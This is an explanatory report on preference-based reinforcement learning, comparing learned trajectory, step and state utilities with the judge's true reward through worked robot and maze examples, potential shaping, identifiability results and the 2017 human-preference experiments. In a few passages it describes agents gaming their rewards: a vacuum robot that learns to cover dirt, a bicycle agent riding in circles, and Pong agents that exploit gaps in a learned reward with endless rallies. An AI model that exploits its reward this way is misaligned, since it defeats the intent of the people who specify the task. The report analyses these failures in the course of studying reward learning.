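# Utility functions versus Markovian reward functions in preference-based reinforcement learning

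## The question and the terms needed to state it

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, from judgements that one piece of behaviour is better than another. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward after each action and learns by trial and error to make the total as large as possible. Somebody has to write the rule that produces the reward, and it is easy to get wrong. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, describe a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt, so it may learn to cover the dirt up. A person who watched the robot do this and also watched it clean properly could immediately pick the better behaviour, even without being able to give either one a score.

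Most methods that learn from such judgements still turn them back into numbers by fitting a scoring function to them, then search for behaviour with a high score. Researchers disagree about whether that function has to estimate what the judge actually values or only has to lead to the right behaviour. The disagreement extends beyond robots and games, because developers also fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) includes preference-based methods in this broader family.

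### A task with no reward

A robot carries a parcel from a loading dock to a desk. At the dock it can turn left into a corridor or right into a kitchen. Both lead to a hall, which leads to the desk, so either route takes three moves. But the kitchen floor is wet, and one in ten attempts to cross it fails and leaves the robot where it was.

A Markov decision process is the standard description of such a task. It has a set of states S (dock, corridor, kitchen, hall, desk) and a set of actions A (left, right, forward). A distribution μ gives the starting state, here always the dock. A transition function δ(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, δ(hall | kitchen, forward) = 0.9. The process also has a reward r(s, a) and a discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next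 depends only on the present state and action. The robot's chance of slipping in the kitchen is one in ten, no matter how it got there or how often it has already slipped.

A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions from the start of the task to its end, and a segment is a shorter stretch of one. If nothing goes wrong, the robot has two possible trajectories:

τ₁ = (dock, left, corridor, forward, hall, forward, desk)

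τ₂ = (dock, right, kitchen, forward, hall, forward, desk)

Suppose for now that a programmer has written a reward function that gives −3 for an attempt to cross the kitchen and −1 for every other move. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, R(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ). With γ = 1, the returns are −3 for τ₁ and −5 for τ₂; with γ = 0.9, they are −2.71 and −4.51.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Because the robot may slip, the same policy can produce different trajectories, so the agent looks for a policy with the highest *expected* return. The optimal policy turns left. Always turning right has an expected undiscounted return of about −5.3, slightly lower than the return of τ₂, because some crossings take more than one attempt.

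This reward is Markov because each number depends only on the current state and action. Some judges' standards don't have that form. Suppose an office manager cares only about wet wheel marks on the hall carpet. For her, moving from the hall to the desk is worse after the kitchen than after the corridor, and no single number for "forward in the hall" can express this. One could add "wheels wet" to the state, but someone has to think of it. Wirth and colleagues warn that the Markov assumption fails easily when the judge knows more about the state than the policy does.

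*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses MDP\R to denote a decision process without its reward, and studies how an agent could learn in one from an expert's demonstrations. Wirth and colleagues replace the reward with preferences. Their process is the sextuple (S, A, μ, δ, γ, ρ), where ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) is the probability that the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂. They use a probability because judges make mistakes. The learner does not know ρ and sees only a sample of judgements.

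Without a return to maximise, the agent needs another objective. Wirth and colleagues count a preference for τ₁ over τ₂ as satisfied if the policy makes τ₁ more probable than τ₂, but they add that this condition is too weak. In the parcel robot example, a policy that turns right half the time produces τ₁ with probability 0.5 and τ₂ with probability 0.45. It satisfies the manager's preference but still sends the robot through the kitchen on half its trips. Maximising the difference between the two probabilities fixes this case. With many judgements, though, improving the fit to one can worsen the fit to another, and some may contradict each other. The usual way to settle such conflicts is to use a scoring function, which also applies to trajectories that nobody has judged.

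### From comparisons to scores

Judges can compare two actions in a state, two states, or two trajectories. Comparing trajectories is the most common method and the least demanding for the judge, who only has to look at how things turned out. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and agents that play Atari games using answers from contractors, who watched pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. For each pair, a contractor chose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and each task needed several hundred to several thousand answers. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the "can't tell" answers.

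For the Atari games, contractors were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to disregard how the agent had got into its situation. These instructions partly restrict contractors to judgements that a Markov reward could have produced. If the office manager followed such instructions and saw only a clip of the hall, she would have to ignore what she cares about.

The Bradley-Terry model links these answers to scores. It assumes that the log-odds of preferring one option to another equal the difference between their scores. Writing U for the score,

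P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(U(τ₂) − U(τ₁))).

If τ₁ scores −3 and τ₂ scores −5, the difference is 2 and the probability that τ₁ is preferred is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Scores of 102 and 100 give the same probability because only the difference matters. Doubling the difference to 4 raises the probability to 0.98, and equal scores give 0.5. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap in Elo points determining the predicted probability of winning.

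An algorithm learns the scores by adjusting U to make the collected judgements as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the sum of −log P over the judges' choices. Under the scores above, a judge who picks τ₁ adds 0.13 to that sum, and one who picks τ₂ adds 2.13, which pushes the two scores closer together. Christiano and colleagues also allowed a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the better clip is obvious. This allowance lowers the probability of picking τ₁ from 0.88 to 0.84 and means that the probability can't exceed 0.95, however large the gap in scores.

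The formula does not specify what the scores measure. The usual choice is partial return, the sum of rewards along the segment, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) still describes this as the most common preference model. This choice makes a contested assumption about how people judge segments.

### Two meanings of "utility"

The literature often calls the learned score a utility, and anyone who has met that word in economics or philosophy should be careful here. In decision theory a utility function represents a person's preferences over lotteries, meaning options with uncertain results, through its expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses three holidays as an example. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff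 and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The zero and the unit are free, but once they are in place the spacing is not, and the spacing tells us which gambles she would accept. (Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved which conditions on preferences guarantee that such a function exists.)

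Wirth and colleagues use "utility" more loosely, for a learned estimate of whatever standard the judge applies. They avoid calling it a "reward" because the estimate can change during training and because the judge's real reward may depend on history in a way the estimate cannot represent. They note in a footnote to their survey that this use may differ from the one in utility theory. The looser sense is still in use. In *PAWS*, for example, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) use "utility function" for any reward or advantage model that an algorithm trains on comparisons. From here on, this report also uses "utility" in the looser sense.

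The difference matters because a policy is a kind of lottery. Turning right gives the parcel robot a 90% chance of a clean crossing and a 10% chance of at least one slip, and an algorithm that maximises expected utility averages over those results. Numbers that only rank the results can't be meaningfully averaged. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an even chance of 2 or 4 has an expected utility of 3, while an even chance of 0 or 5 has 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the ranking of the four results but raises the second gamble's expected utility to 5, making it the better choice. The Bradley-Terry model infers the spacing between options from how consistently judges choose one over another, which need not match the spacing that would describe the risks they are willing to take.

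### Three utilities for one preference

Wirth and colleagues sort utilities by what they attach the number to. Suppose the manager has watched both routes and prefers τ₁.

A *return-based* utility, or trajectory utility, assigns one number U(τ) to the whole trajectory. It is usually a weighted sum of features, such as how many times the robot entered the kitchen. The values U(τ₁) = 2 and U(τ₂) = 0 fit the manager's choice, and the method can assign them without identifying which step she objected to.

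With a *reward-based* utility, or step utility, each state and action gets a number U(s, a), and a trajectory's score is the sum of these numbers. The programmer's old numbers, −1 for each move and −3 for crossing the kitchen, would work, giving totals of −3 and −5. Assigning −3 to turning right at the dock and −1 to everything else, including the crossing, would also work. Taranovic and colleagues stress this ambiguity because training constrains only the sum over a segment, while most algorithms then use the individual numbers. A step utility is attractive because it has the form of a Markov reward, so any standard reinforcement learning method can maximise it.

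A *value-based* utility U(s) scores a state by its long-term prospects, assuming optimal behaviour from there on. Algorithms of this type normally learn from comparisons of states, in which the judge has to consider what could follow from each state. The manager's choice can serve as such a comparison because the two trajectories first differ at the second state. We can read it as a judgement that the corridor is a better place to be than the kitchen, and set U(corridor) = 2 and U(kitchen) = 0. The agent then picks the action whose next state has the highest expected utility, which requires it to know or estimate δ.

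In all three cases the gap is 2, the Bradley-Terry probability of the manager's choice is 0.88, and the robot turns left. The choices differ when the building changes. Suppose someone locks the far end of the corridor, so that moving forward there achieves nothing. An agent that plans afresh with the programmer's step numbers finds that it would lose 1 on every futile move, without end, so it goes through the kitchen. An agent with the old state values still turns left, into the dead end. The survey argues that step utilities are easier to carry over to new settings because value-based utilities always presuppose a particular optimal policy. Even so, the advantage depends on which step utility the algorithm learned. One with 0 for ordinary moves and −2 for the kitchen would fit the manager's choice just as well, but it would not penalize waiting at the locked door.

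### What the learner has to find

None of these three utilities is the manager's own standard, which was about the hall carpet, but all of them produce the behaviour she wants in the original building. If someone put a doormat at the hall door, she would stop minding the kitchen, but all three utilities would still penalise it.

Must the learner recover the judge's reward function, or only a function that leads to the same policy? This question predates learning from comparisons. Abbeel and Ng showed that an agent learning from demonstrations can perform nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function, provided the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Work on comparisons often leaves the question unstated, and Kaufmann and colleagues remark that researchers tacitly assume the learned utility has the same optimal policy as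 the true reward.

Researchers give five answers to this question. Wirth and colleagues hold that a utility only needs to share an optimal policy with the judge's reward. Christiano and colleagues learn a reward for each step and pass it to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Other researchers score the trajectory as a whole, which allows standards that depend on history, as in the non-Markovian work that Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2022) review in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how far each decision falls short of the best one available, so their preferences carry information about the optimal advantage, which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. Finally, some methods use no utility. They rank policies against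 each other or, like the contrastive preference learning described in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, fit a policy directly to the judgements.

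## The view that matching the optimal policy is enough

Wirth and colleagues note that the judge's preferences may come from a true reward that isn't Markov, in which case a learner that fits a Markov reward can't reconstruct it. They argue that the learner doesn't have to, because any function that leads to the same optimal policy is sufficient.

*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) gives the example of an agent that collects gold coins in a maze with traps. Its utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if it gets out and zero if it doesn't. If the state records only the agent's location, no single reward for picking up a coin matches this utility, because a coin's contribution depends on how many the agent already has and on whether it gets out. If it does, a second coin adds ln 2 − ln 1 = 0.69 and a third adds 0.41, but if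 it ends up in a trap, no coin adds anything.

In a version of the maze with two routes, the safe route has two coins and always leads out, while the risky one has three coins, followed by a 40% chance of falling into a trap. The safe route has an expected utility of ln 2, or 0.69, against 0.6 × ln 3, or 0.66, for the risky one, so the agent should take the safe route. A step utility that gives 1 for each coin and −5 for a trap leads to the same choice, with 2 for the safe route and 3 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 for the risky one. The −5 is arbitrary, and coins don't have a constant value here, but neither fault changes the agent's choice in this maze.

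The learner needs a utility whose optimal policies are all optimal for the judge as well. Sharing one optimal policy with the judge's reward is not enough, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so passes that test, yet it is useless. A utility meets the stronger condition if it is optimality-equivalent to the judge's reward, meaning that the two have exactly the same optimal policies. The functions the learner can fit must also include a utility that meets this condition, and for some tasks no Markov reward does.

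### A score that keeps changing

Wirth and colleagues prefer "utility" to "reward" partly because the estimate can change during training. In the general scheme they describe, the agent produces trajectories with its current policy, the algorithm picks a pair, and the judge compares the two. The algorithm then refits the utility to all the judgements so far, computes a new policy from it, and repeats the process. A move that scored 2 in one round may therefore score −1 in the next, although neither the task nor the judge has changed.

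Wirth and colleagues call this concept drift, the machine-learning term for a target that changes while a program is learning it. The agent therefore has to explore possible utilities as well as possible policies. Drift would be a problem if the scores were supposed to measure the judge's reward, because each revision would show that the previous scores were wrong. But if only the optimal policy matters, a revision that leaves that policy unchanged hasn't fixed any error that matters.

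Researchers still work this way. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) uses an unknown reward for whole trajectories, which may be non-Markovian, as its objective. The algorithm estimates a reward model only as "a convenient parameterization", and all the guarantees concern the comparison probabilities that the model implies.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

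The idea came from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that this problem has no unique answer. Even perfect knowledge of the optimal behaviour does not identify the reward behind it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, which always includes the zero reward.

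Demonstrations in a single task therefore don't contain enough information to recover the true reward. Cao and colleagues show that a learner can recover the reward up to a constant if it sees the same reward pursued under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Their result applies to agents whose objective also favours some randomness in their actions. Whether the additional demonstrations are worth collecting depends on what the reward will be used for.

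The guarantee that Abbeel and Ng proved for learning from demonstrations shows how a learner can do without the true reward. One of their examples is driving, where the features of a state might record whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. The expert's unknown reward gives these features weights w, whose sizes add up to at most 1. For any policy π, let μ(π) be the list of expected discounted totals of the features. The expected return of π is then w · μ(π). If the learner finds a policy whose totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's totals μ*, then

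|w · μ(π) − w · μ*| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ*‖ ≤ ε.

This holds for every permitted w, so it holds for the expert's weights, whatever they are. To find such a policy, the algorithm repeatedly picks the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, then computes the optimal policy for those weights. It stops when the margin is no more than ε, at which point some mixture of the policies it has found is close enough to the expert. The last weights it picks may be very different from the expert's.

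This is probably the clearest result supporting the view, but it relies on demonstrations. A judge who only compares clips never supplies μ*, so the bound doesn't directly apply to learning from preferences.

### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which differences between rewards are harmless in every environment. They were studying the bonuses that programmers often add to a reward to guide an agent towards a distant goal, which can backfire. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The experimenters rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

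Suppose every move gives a reward of −1 and the programmer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can do this forever. The programmer can fix this by also subtracting 3 for each step back, so that going forward and back gives −2, as it did without the bonus.

Potential shaping generalises this remedy. The programmer chooses a potential Φ(s), any number for each state, and replaces the reward r with

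r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Consider a trajectory that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. Its new return is the old one plus the discounted sum of the added terms:

R′(τ) = R(τ) + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The potential of every other intermediate state cancels in the same way, leaving

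R′(τ) = R(τ) + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force in physics, such as gravity. The potential energy a climber gains depends on the starting and ending heights, not on the route taken.

The agent has no influence over the starting state, so −Φ(s₀) can't affect its choices. The other leftover term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), shrinks to zero in a task that goes on forever if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, but it may not in a task that ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. The good ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the bad one has no reward and a potential of 1,000. After shaping, the move into the good ending is worth 100 + 10γ and the move into the bad one is worth 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the bad ending for any γ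 above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever a trajectory stops, including when the programmer cuts it off after a fixed number of steps.

Under that condition, the return of every trajectory from a given start shifts by the same amount. Random events along the way don't affect this shift, because the cancellation happens on each trajectory separately. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, which preserves the whole ranking of policies, including which one is best. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

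Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any change to the reward other than potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant can make a bad policy optimal in some environment, unless we assume more about the task. Jenner and colleagues showed that even if we know which transitions are impossible, potential shaping is still the only thing we can safely add to an arbitrary reward, provided that the possible transitions allow different actions to lead to different next states.

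### Three routes from one state

Suppose an agent starts in state S and can move left to A or right to B. This first move gives no reward. The next move ends the task and gives a reward of 3 from A or 2 from B. There is no discounting. We call this reward function *late reward*.

Suppose the potentials are 3 at A, 2 at B, and 0 at S and at the end. The reward for going left is then 0 + 3 − 0 = 3, and the reward for moving out of A is 3 + 0 − 3 = 0. The reward for going right is 2, and the reward for moving out of B is 0. This new reward, *early pay*, differs from late pay at every step but gives the same returns, 3 and 2. (With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards for the first moves would be 2.7 and 1.8, the discounted values of the later rewards at the start.) If a learner recovered early pay when the judge had late pay in mind, it would have the wrong reward for every step, but its agent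 would still act optimally.

A third reward, *left bonus*, gives 1 for going left and 0 for anything else. The returns are now 1 and 0, but left is still best. This reward is also a potential shaping of late pay. Raising the potential of S from 0 to 2 subtracts 2 from the reward for the agent's first move, whichever move it is, so both returns fall by 2.

With only two routes, every reward that favours left is a shaped and rescaled version of late pay. So suppose the agent can also go straight ahead to a state C, where its next move pays 1. Late pay now gives returns of 3 for left, 2 for right and 1 for straight ahead, while left bonus gives 1, 0 and 0. Shaping and rescaling cannot turn one into the other, because left bonus gives the same return for right and straight ahead and late pay does not. The two rewards are still optimality-equivalent here. They would not be if the way to A were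 blocked, but the survey's claim only requires them to agree on the best policy in the environment at hand.

### When data are good enough

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) turn this kind of reasoning into a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They restate the survey's claim almost word for word, then ask when a given kind of data guarantees that the learned reward has the right optimal policies.

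They treat a data source as a function f that takes a true reward R and returns everything a learner could observe, given unlimited data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data will tell R₁ from R₂. The source thus sorts all possible rewards into groups, and a learner can at best find the right group. An application is a function g that takes a reward and returns whatever we want to compute from it, for example the set of optimal policies. It sorts the rewards into groups as well, this time of rewards that we can safely confuse. The data are sufficient if

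f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂) for all R₁ and R₂.

Each group of reward functions that the data source leaves unresolved must fit inside one of the application's groups. Skalse and colleagues use "ambiguity" for the size of the data source's groups and "tolerance for ambiguity" for the size of the application's groups.

Four rewards for the three-route task illustrate this. The fourth, *right bonus*, gives 1 for going right and 0 otherwise.

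| Reward | Return: left | Return: right | Return: straight ahead | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late pay | 3 | 2 | 1 | left |
| Early pay | 3 | 2 | 1 | left |
| Left bonus | 1 | 0 | 0 | left |
| Right bonus | 0 | 1 | 0 | right |

A learner that sees the exact return of each route can't tell late pay from early pay, but it can identify each of the other two rewards. A learner that only watches an optimal agent can't tell late pay, early pay and left bonus apart, because the agent goes left under all three. Both kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy, since the rewards each learner confuses have the same one. Watching the optimal agent isn't enough to rank all the policies, because it doesn't show whether going right is better than going straight ahead. Neither kind of data is enough to determine the reward for each step.

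Skalse and colleagues also describe exactly which changes to the reward preserve the optimal policies in a fixed environment. A new reward does so if some function Ψ, which assigns a number to each state, meets the following condition. In every state s, an action's expected new reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s) if the action was optimal, and is less than Ψ(s) if it wasn't. For left bonus, Ψ can be 1 at S and 0 elsewhere. Going left then gives exactly 1, and the other two moves each fall short by 1. Under late pay they fell short by 1 and 2. Potential shaping preserves these shortfalls, while the wider class of changes only has to preserve which of them are zero.

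This much freedom supports the survey's argument. Skalse and colleagues find that, in a fixed environment, most of the data sources they study are enough to compute an optimal policy. Comparisons from a judge who never makes mistakes are a surprising exception.

The framework doesn't cover everything the survey claims. Skalse and colleagues assume that the true reward is Markov, while the survey's argument starts from judges whose reward is not. One could enlarge the set of rewards to include the office manager's feelings about her carpet. But a learner that can only fit step utilities might then find that none of them reproduces the judge's choices exactly, and the test doesn't determine which one the learner would settle on. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that real data seldom come from the process an algorithm assumes.

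They also point out that reinforcement learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking. With Left bonus, for example, an agent that never tries going left would learn nothing about which of the other two routes to take.

### From a good fit to a good policy

So far the utility has either had the right optimal policy or not. In practice, an algorithm fits a utility to a finite set of judgements, and the fit can be better or worse. Wirth and colleagues distinguish the loss on the utility, which measures how badly the scores predict the judgements, from the loss on the policy, which measures how far the policy fails to produce the preferred trajectories rather than the rejected ones. Algorithms of this type reduce the loss on the utility. Wirth and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between the two losses is unclear in general,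 because the policy depends on how the environment behaves and the utility does not. Researchers assume that maximising expected utility will produce more of the trajectories that judges prefer.

The two routes through A and B show how the assumption could fail. Suppose the algorithm has learned payments of 2.5 at A and 2 at B, when the true payments are 3 and 2. For a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model, the average loss per comparison is 0.61, compared with 0.58 for the true payments. If going left always leads to A, the error is harmless. But if going left reaches A only three times in four and otherwise ends the task with no payment, it is truly worth 2.25, which is better than the 2 from going right. Under the learned utility it is worth only 1.875, so the agent goes right. The loss on the utility is the same in both cases.

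In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a low enough expected error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, the amount by which a policy's expected return falls short of the best possible. But they also prove that a reward with a low error on the data can still produce a policy with high regret. This happens mainly because the agent moves away from the situations the data covered as it improves its policy.

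In the three-route task, suppose that only 1% of the data concerns going straight ahead, with the rest split evenly between left and right. The algorithm learns the correct returns for left and right, 3 and 2, but learns 4 instead of 1 for going straight ahead. Its average error is only 0.03, but the agent goes straight ahead every time and gets 1 instead of 3. An average error below 0.02 would have ruled this out, because any mistake large enough to make going straight ahead look best would have raised the average to at least 0.02. If the route made up 0.1% of the data, the average error would have to be below 0.002.

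## The view that a reward for each step should be learned

If any utility with the right optimal policies is good enough, a designer can choose whichever form is easiest to work with. Many researchers choose a step utility because any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it.

Most of those algorithms rely on the Bellman equation. Let V(s) be the highest expected total that the agent can still collect from state s onwards. Then

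V(s) = maxₐ [U(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ δ(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

That is, the value of a state is the score for the best action now plus the expected value of the next state. In the parcel robot example, the programmer gives −3 for an attempt to cross the kitchen and −1 for any other move, with no discounting. V is 0 at the desk, −1 in the hall and −2 in the corridor. An attempt to cross the kitchen fails one time in ten, so V(kitchen) = −3 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × V(kitchen), which gives −4.33. At the dock, turning left is therefore worth −3 and turning right −5.33.

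This calculation needs only one number per state, regardless of how the robot got there. A trajectory utility doesn't generally allow that, because the value of being in the hall may depend on the robot's route there. With two actions available at each of twenty steps, there are more than a million action sequences to consider.

A step utility can also score behaviour that no judge has seen, including unfinished attempts. In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 comparisons, each between two 25-step clips. These covered at most 275,000 steps, about half a per cent of the 50 million each agent trained on, and the learned reward supplied the feedback for the rest. Kaufmann and colleagues liken this to semi-supervised learning, in which a program learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They add that developers can evaluate the learned reward separately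 from the policy.

Supporters of step utilities also expect them to carry over to new tasks, because these utilities don't depend on the environment's dynamics. If the kitchen floor dried out and the robot stopped slipping, V(kitchen) would rise from −4.33 to −4, but the −3 for each attempt could stay the same. Wirth and colleagues argue that this independence often makes step utilities simpler than state values, and so easier to learn. But it doesn't guarantee that they transfer, as the locked corridor showed.

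### The standard loop

The usual procedure starts with a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a number, r̂(s, a). A segment's score is the sum of the network's outputs over its steps. Training fits these sums to the judgements collected so far, using the Bradley-Terry model. A reinforcement learning algorithm then treats each r̂(s, a) as the reward for that step and improves the policy. The new policy supplies new segments for the judge to compare, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues ran these processes in parallel, so the agent didn't have to wait for judgements.

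The judge never identifies the step that mattered, so the network has to assign credit. Suppose all its outputs start at 0 and the manager prefers τ₁, the corridor route, to τ₂, the kitchen route. The model gives this choice a probability of 0.5, and the loss is equally sensitive to the output at every step. If each output could change independently, training would raise the outputs for turning left and for the corridor, and lower those for turning right and for the kitchen, all by the same amount. The output for the hall would not change, because the hall appears in both trajectories.

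This comparison doesn't show whether the judge disliked the right turn or the kitchen. A clip that starts in the kitchen would help, because it includes the kitchen without the right turn. But Wirth and colleagues point out that when clips have different starting points, the judge may be reacting to the initial situation rather than to what the agent did in it.

To decide which pairs of clips to ask about next, Christiano and colleagues trained three networks on different random samples of the judgements. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

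### The 2017 experiments and their successors

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They knew the true reward for each task but hid it from the agent. For comparison, they trained other agents directly on the true reward and ran the loop with a simulated judge that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 comparisons from the simulated judge, they did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. If so, this supports the view that a useful utility need not equal the true reward.

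The Atari results were more mixed. With the simulated judge, the loop came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong after 3,300 comparisons, but did not match it on Space Invaders or Breakout. The agent trained on 5,500 human comparisons didn't get past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. On the driving game Enduro, training on human comparisons produced a better agent than training on the true reward. The game rewards overtaking, which an agent rarely does by chance, while the judges also gave credit for getting closer to the car in front. All the results with human judges come from single runs.

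The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. They judged the comparisons for this and the other new behaviours themselves.

The loop depends on new comparisons during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the learned reward captured only part of the task, and the agents exploited the gaps. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

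Later methods have improved on the 2017 algorithm mainly in how they explore and choose questions. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe recent deep-learning methods that still score a segment by summing a network's outputs over its steps. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps both the sum and the Bradley-Terry loss, but its agent also learns a model of the environment and plans by using it to simulate possible trajectories. The agent favours trajectories that combine high predicted reward with high uncertainty, so that it learns from carrying them out. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it learned from less experience on average than methods without such a model, though the judge was also simulated.

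Nabail and colleagues describe the reward they learn as a proxy, one of many that would produce the same preferences, and don't claim to recover the judge's reward. Kaufmann and colleagues report renewed interest in language-model training methods that skip the reward model and fit the policy directly.

### Linear rewards and a regret guarantee

It is easier to see what comparisons establish when the step utility is a weighted sum of known features. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, add up each feature along a trajectory to get a list of totals ψ(τ), and look for weights w such that

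w · (ψ(τ₁) − ψ(τ₂)) > 0

whenever the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂. Suppose the features count the steps that the parcel robot spends in the kitchen and in the hall. The totals are (0, 1) for the corridor route and (1, 1) for the kitchen route, so the difference is (−1, 0). The manager's preference therefore requires a negative weight for the kitchen and leaves the weight for the hall completely open.

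Many different sets of weights usually satisfy all the judgements, and some judgements may conflict. The simpler of the paper's two methods keeps every weight between −1 and 1 and maximises the sum of the differences, counting a difference double when it violates a judgement. Linear programming solves this in under a tenth of a second. A Bayesian version also estimates how uncertain the weights are, but it took 80 to 150 seconds per fit and wasn't consistently better.

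The algorithm asked for only two comparisons in the first round and one in each later round. On the acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum that has to swing itself up, it reached a median score of −211 after 15 rounds, compared with −385 for an earlier preference-based method. However, the judge was simulated and made no mistakes, and the task was far simpler than an Atari game. In their later survey, Wirth and colleagues note that non-linear utilities spare the user from defining features but may require more preferences.

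Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved what they describe as the first regret guarantee for learning from preferences. They assume that every trajectory has a utility that is a sum over its state-action pairs:

r̄(τ) = Σₜ r̄(sₜ, aₜ).

They also assume that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another depends only on the difference between their utilities. For the proof, they set this probability to one half plus a multiple of the difference, which is simpler than the Bradley-Terry curve.

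The algorithm maintains a probability distribution over possible transition functions and another over possible rewards. In each round it draws one of each at random, computes the optimal policy for that pair, and repeats this with a second draw. It runs both policies, asks the judge which trajectory was better, and updates the distributions. While the distributions are wide, the two policies tend to differ, so the agent explores. As the distributions narrow, both policies converge on the optimal one.

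Bayesian linear regression handles credit assignment. Suppose the judge has made one comparison and preferred the corridor route. With the standard regularisation parameter set to 1, the estimated reward is 0.1 for turning left and for the corridor, −0.1 for turning right and for the kitchen, and 0 for the hall. The comparison reduces the uncertainty about the difference between the routes, but not about how much of the kitchen route's lower value is due to the right turn and how much to the kitchen. In some later draws the right turn will therefore have the lower reward, and in others the kitchen will, so the agent will try policies that fit each explanation.

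Novoseller and colleagues add up the regret of both policies over T steps in a task with S states and A actions. With probability 1 − δ, where δ is a failure probability that the user sets, the expected total grows at an asymptotic rate of

S √(2AT log A).

Quadrupling T only doubles this expression, so the average regret per step tends to zero. The result is asymptotic, so it doesn't guarantee any particular performance after a given number of steps. In three simulated environments, the algorithm performed competitively with one that saw the numerical rewards. But the simulated judges compared sums of rewards, so the central assumption was true by design.

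### A judge who sees more than the agent

With a human judge, the assumption can fail as it did for the office manager, who cares about wet wheels that the robot's state doesn't record. Suppose the robot can now cross the hall directly over the carpet or go round the edge on tiles, and the manager prefers the direct route if the carpet stays clean. She scores crossing the carpet 2 with dry wheels and −2 with wet wheels, and she scores the tiles 1, but r̂ assigns only one number to crossing the carpet.

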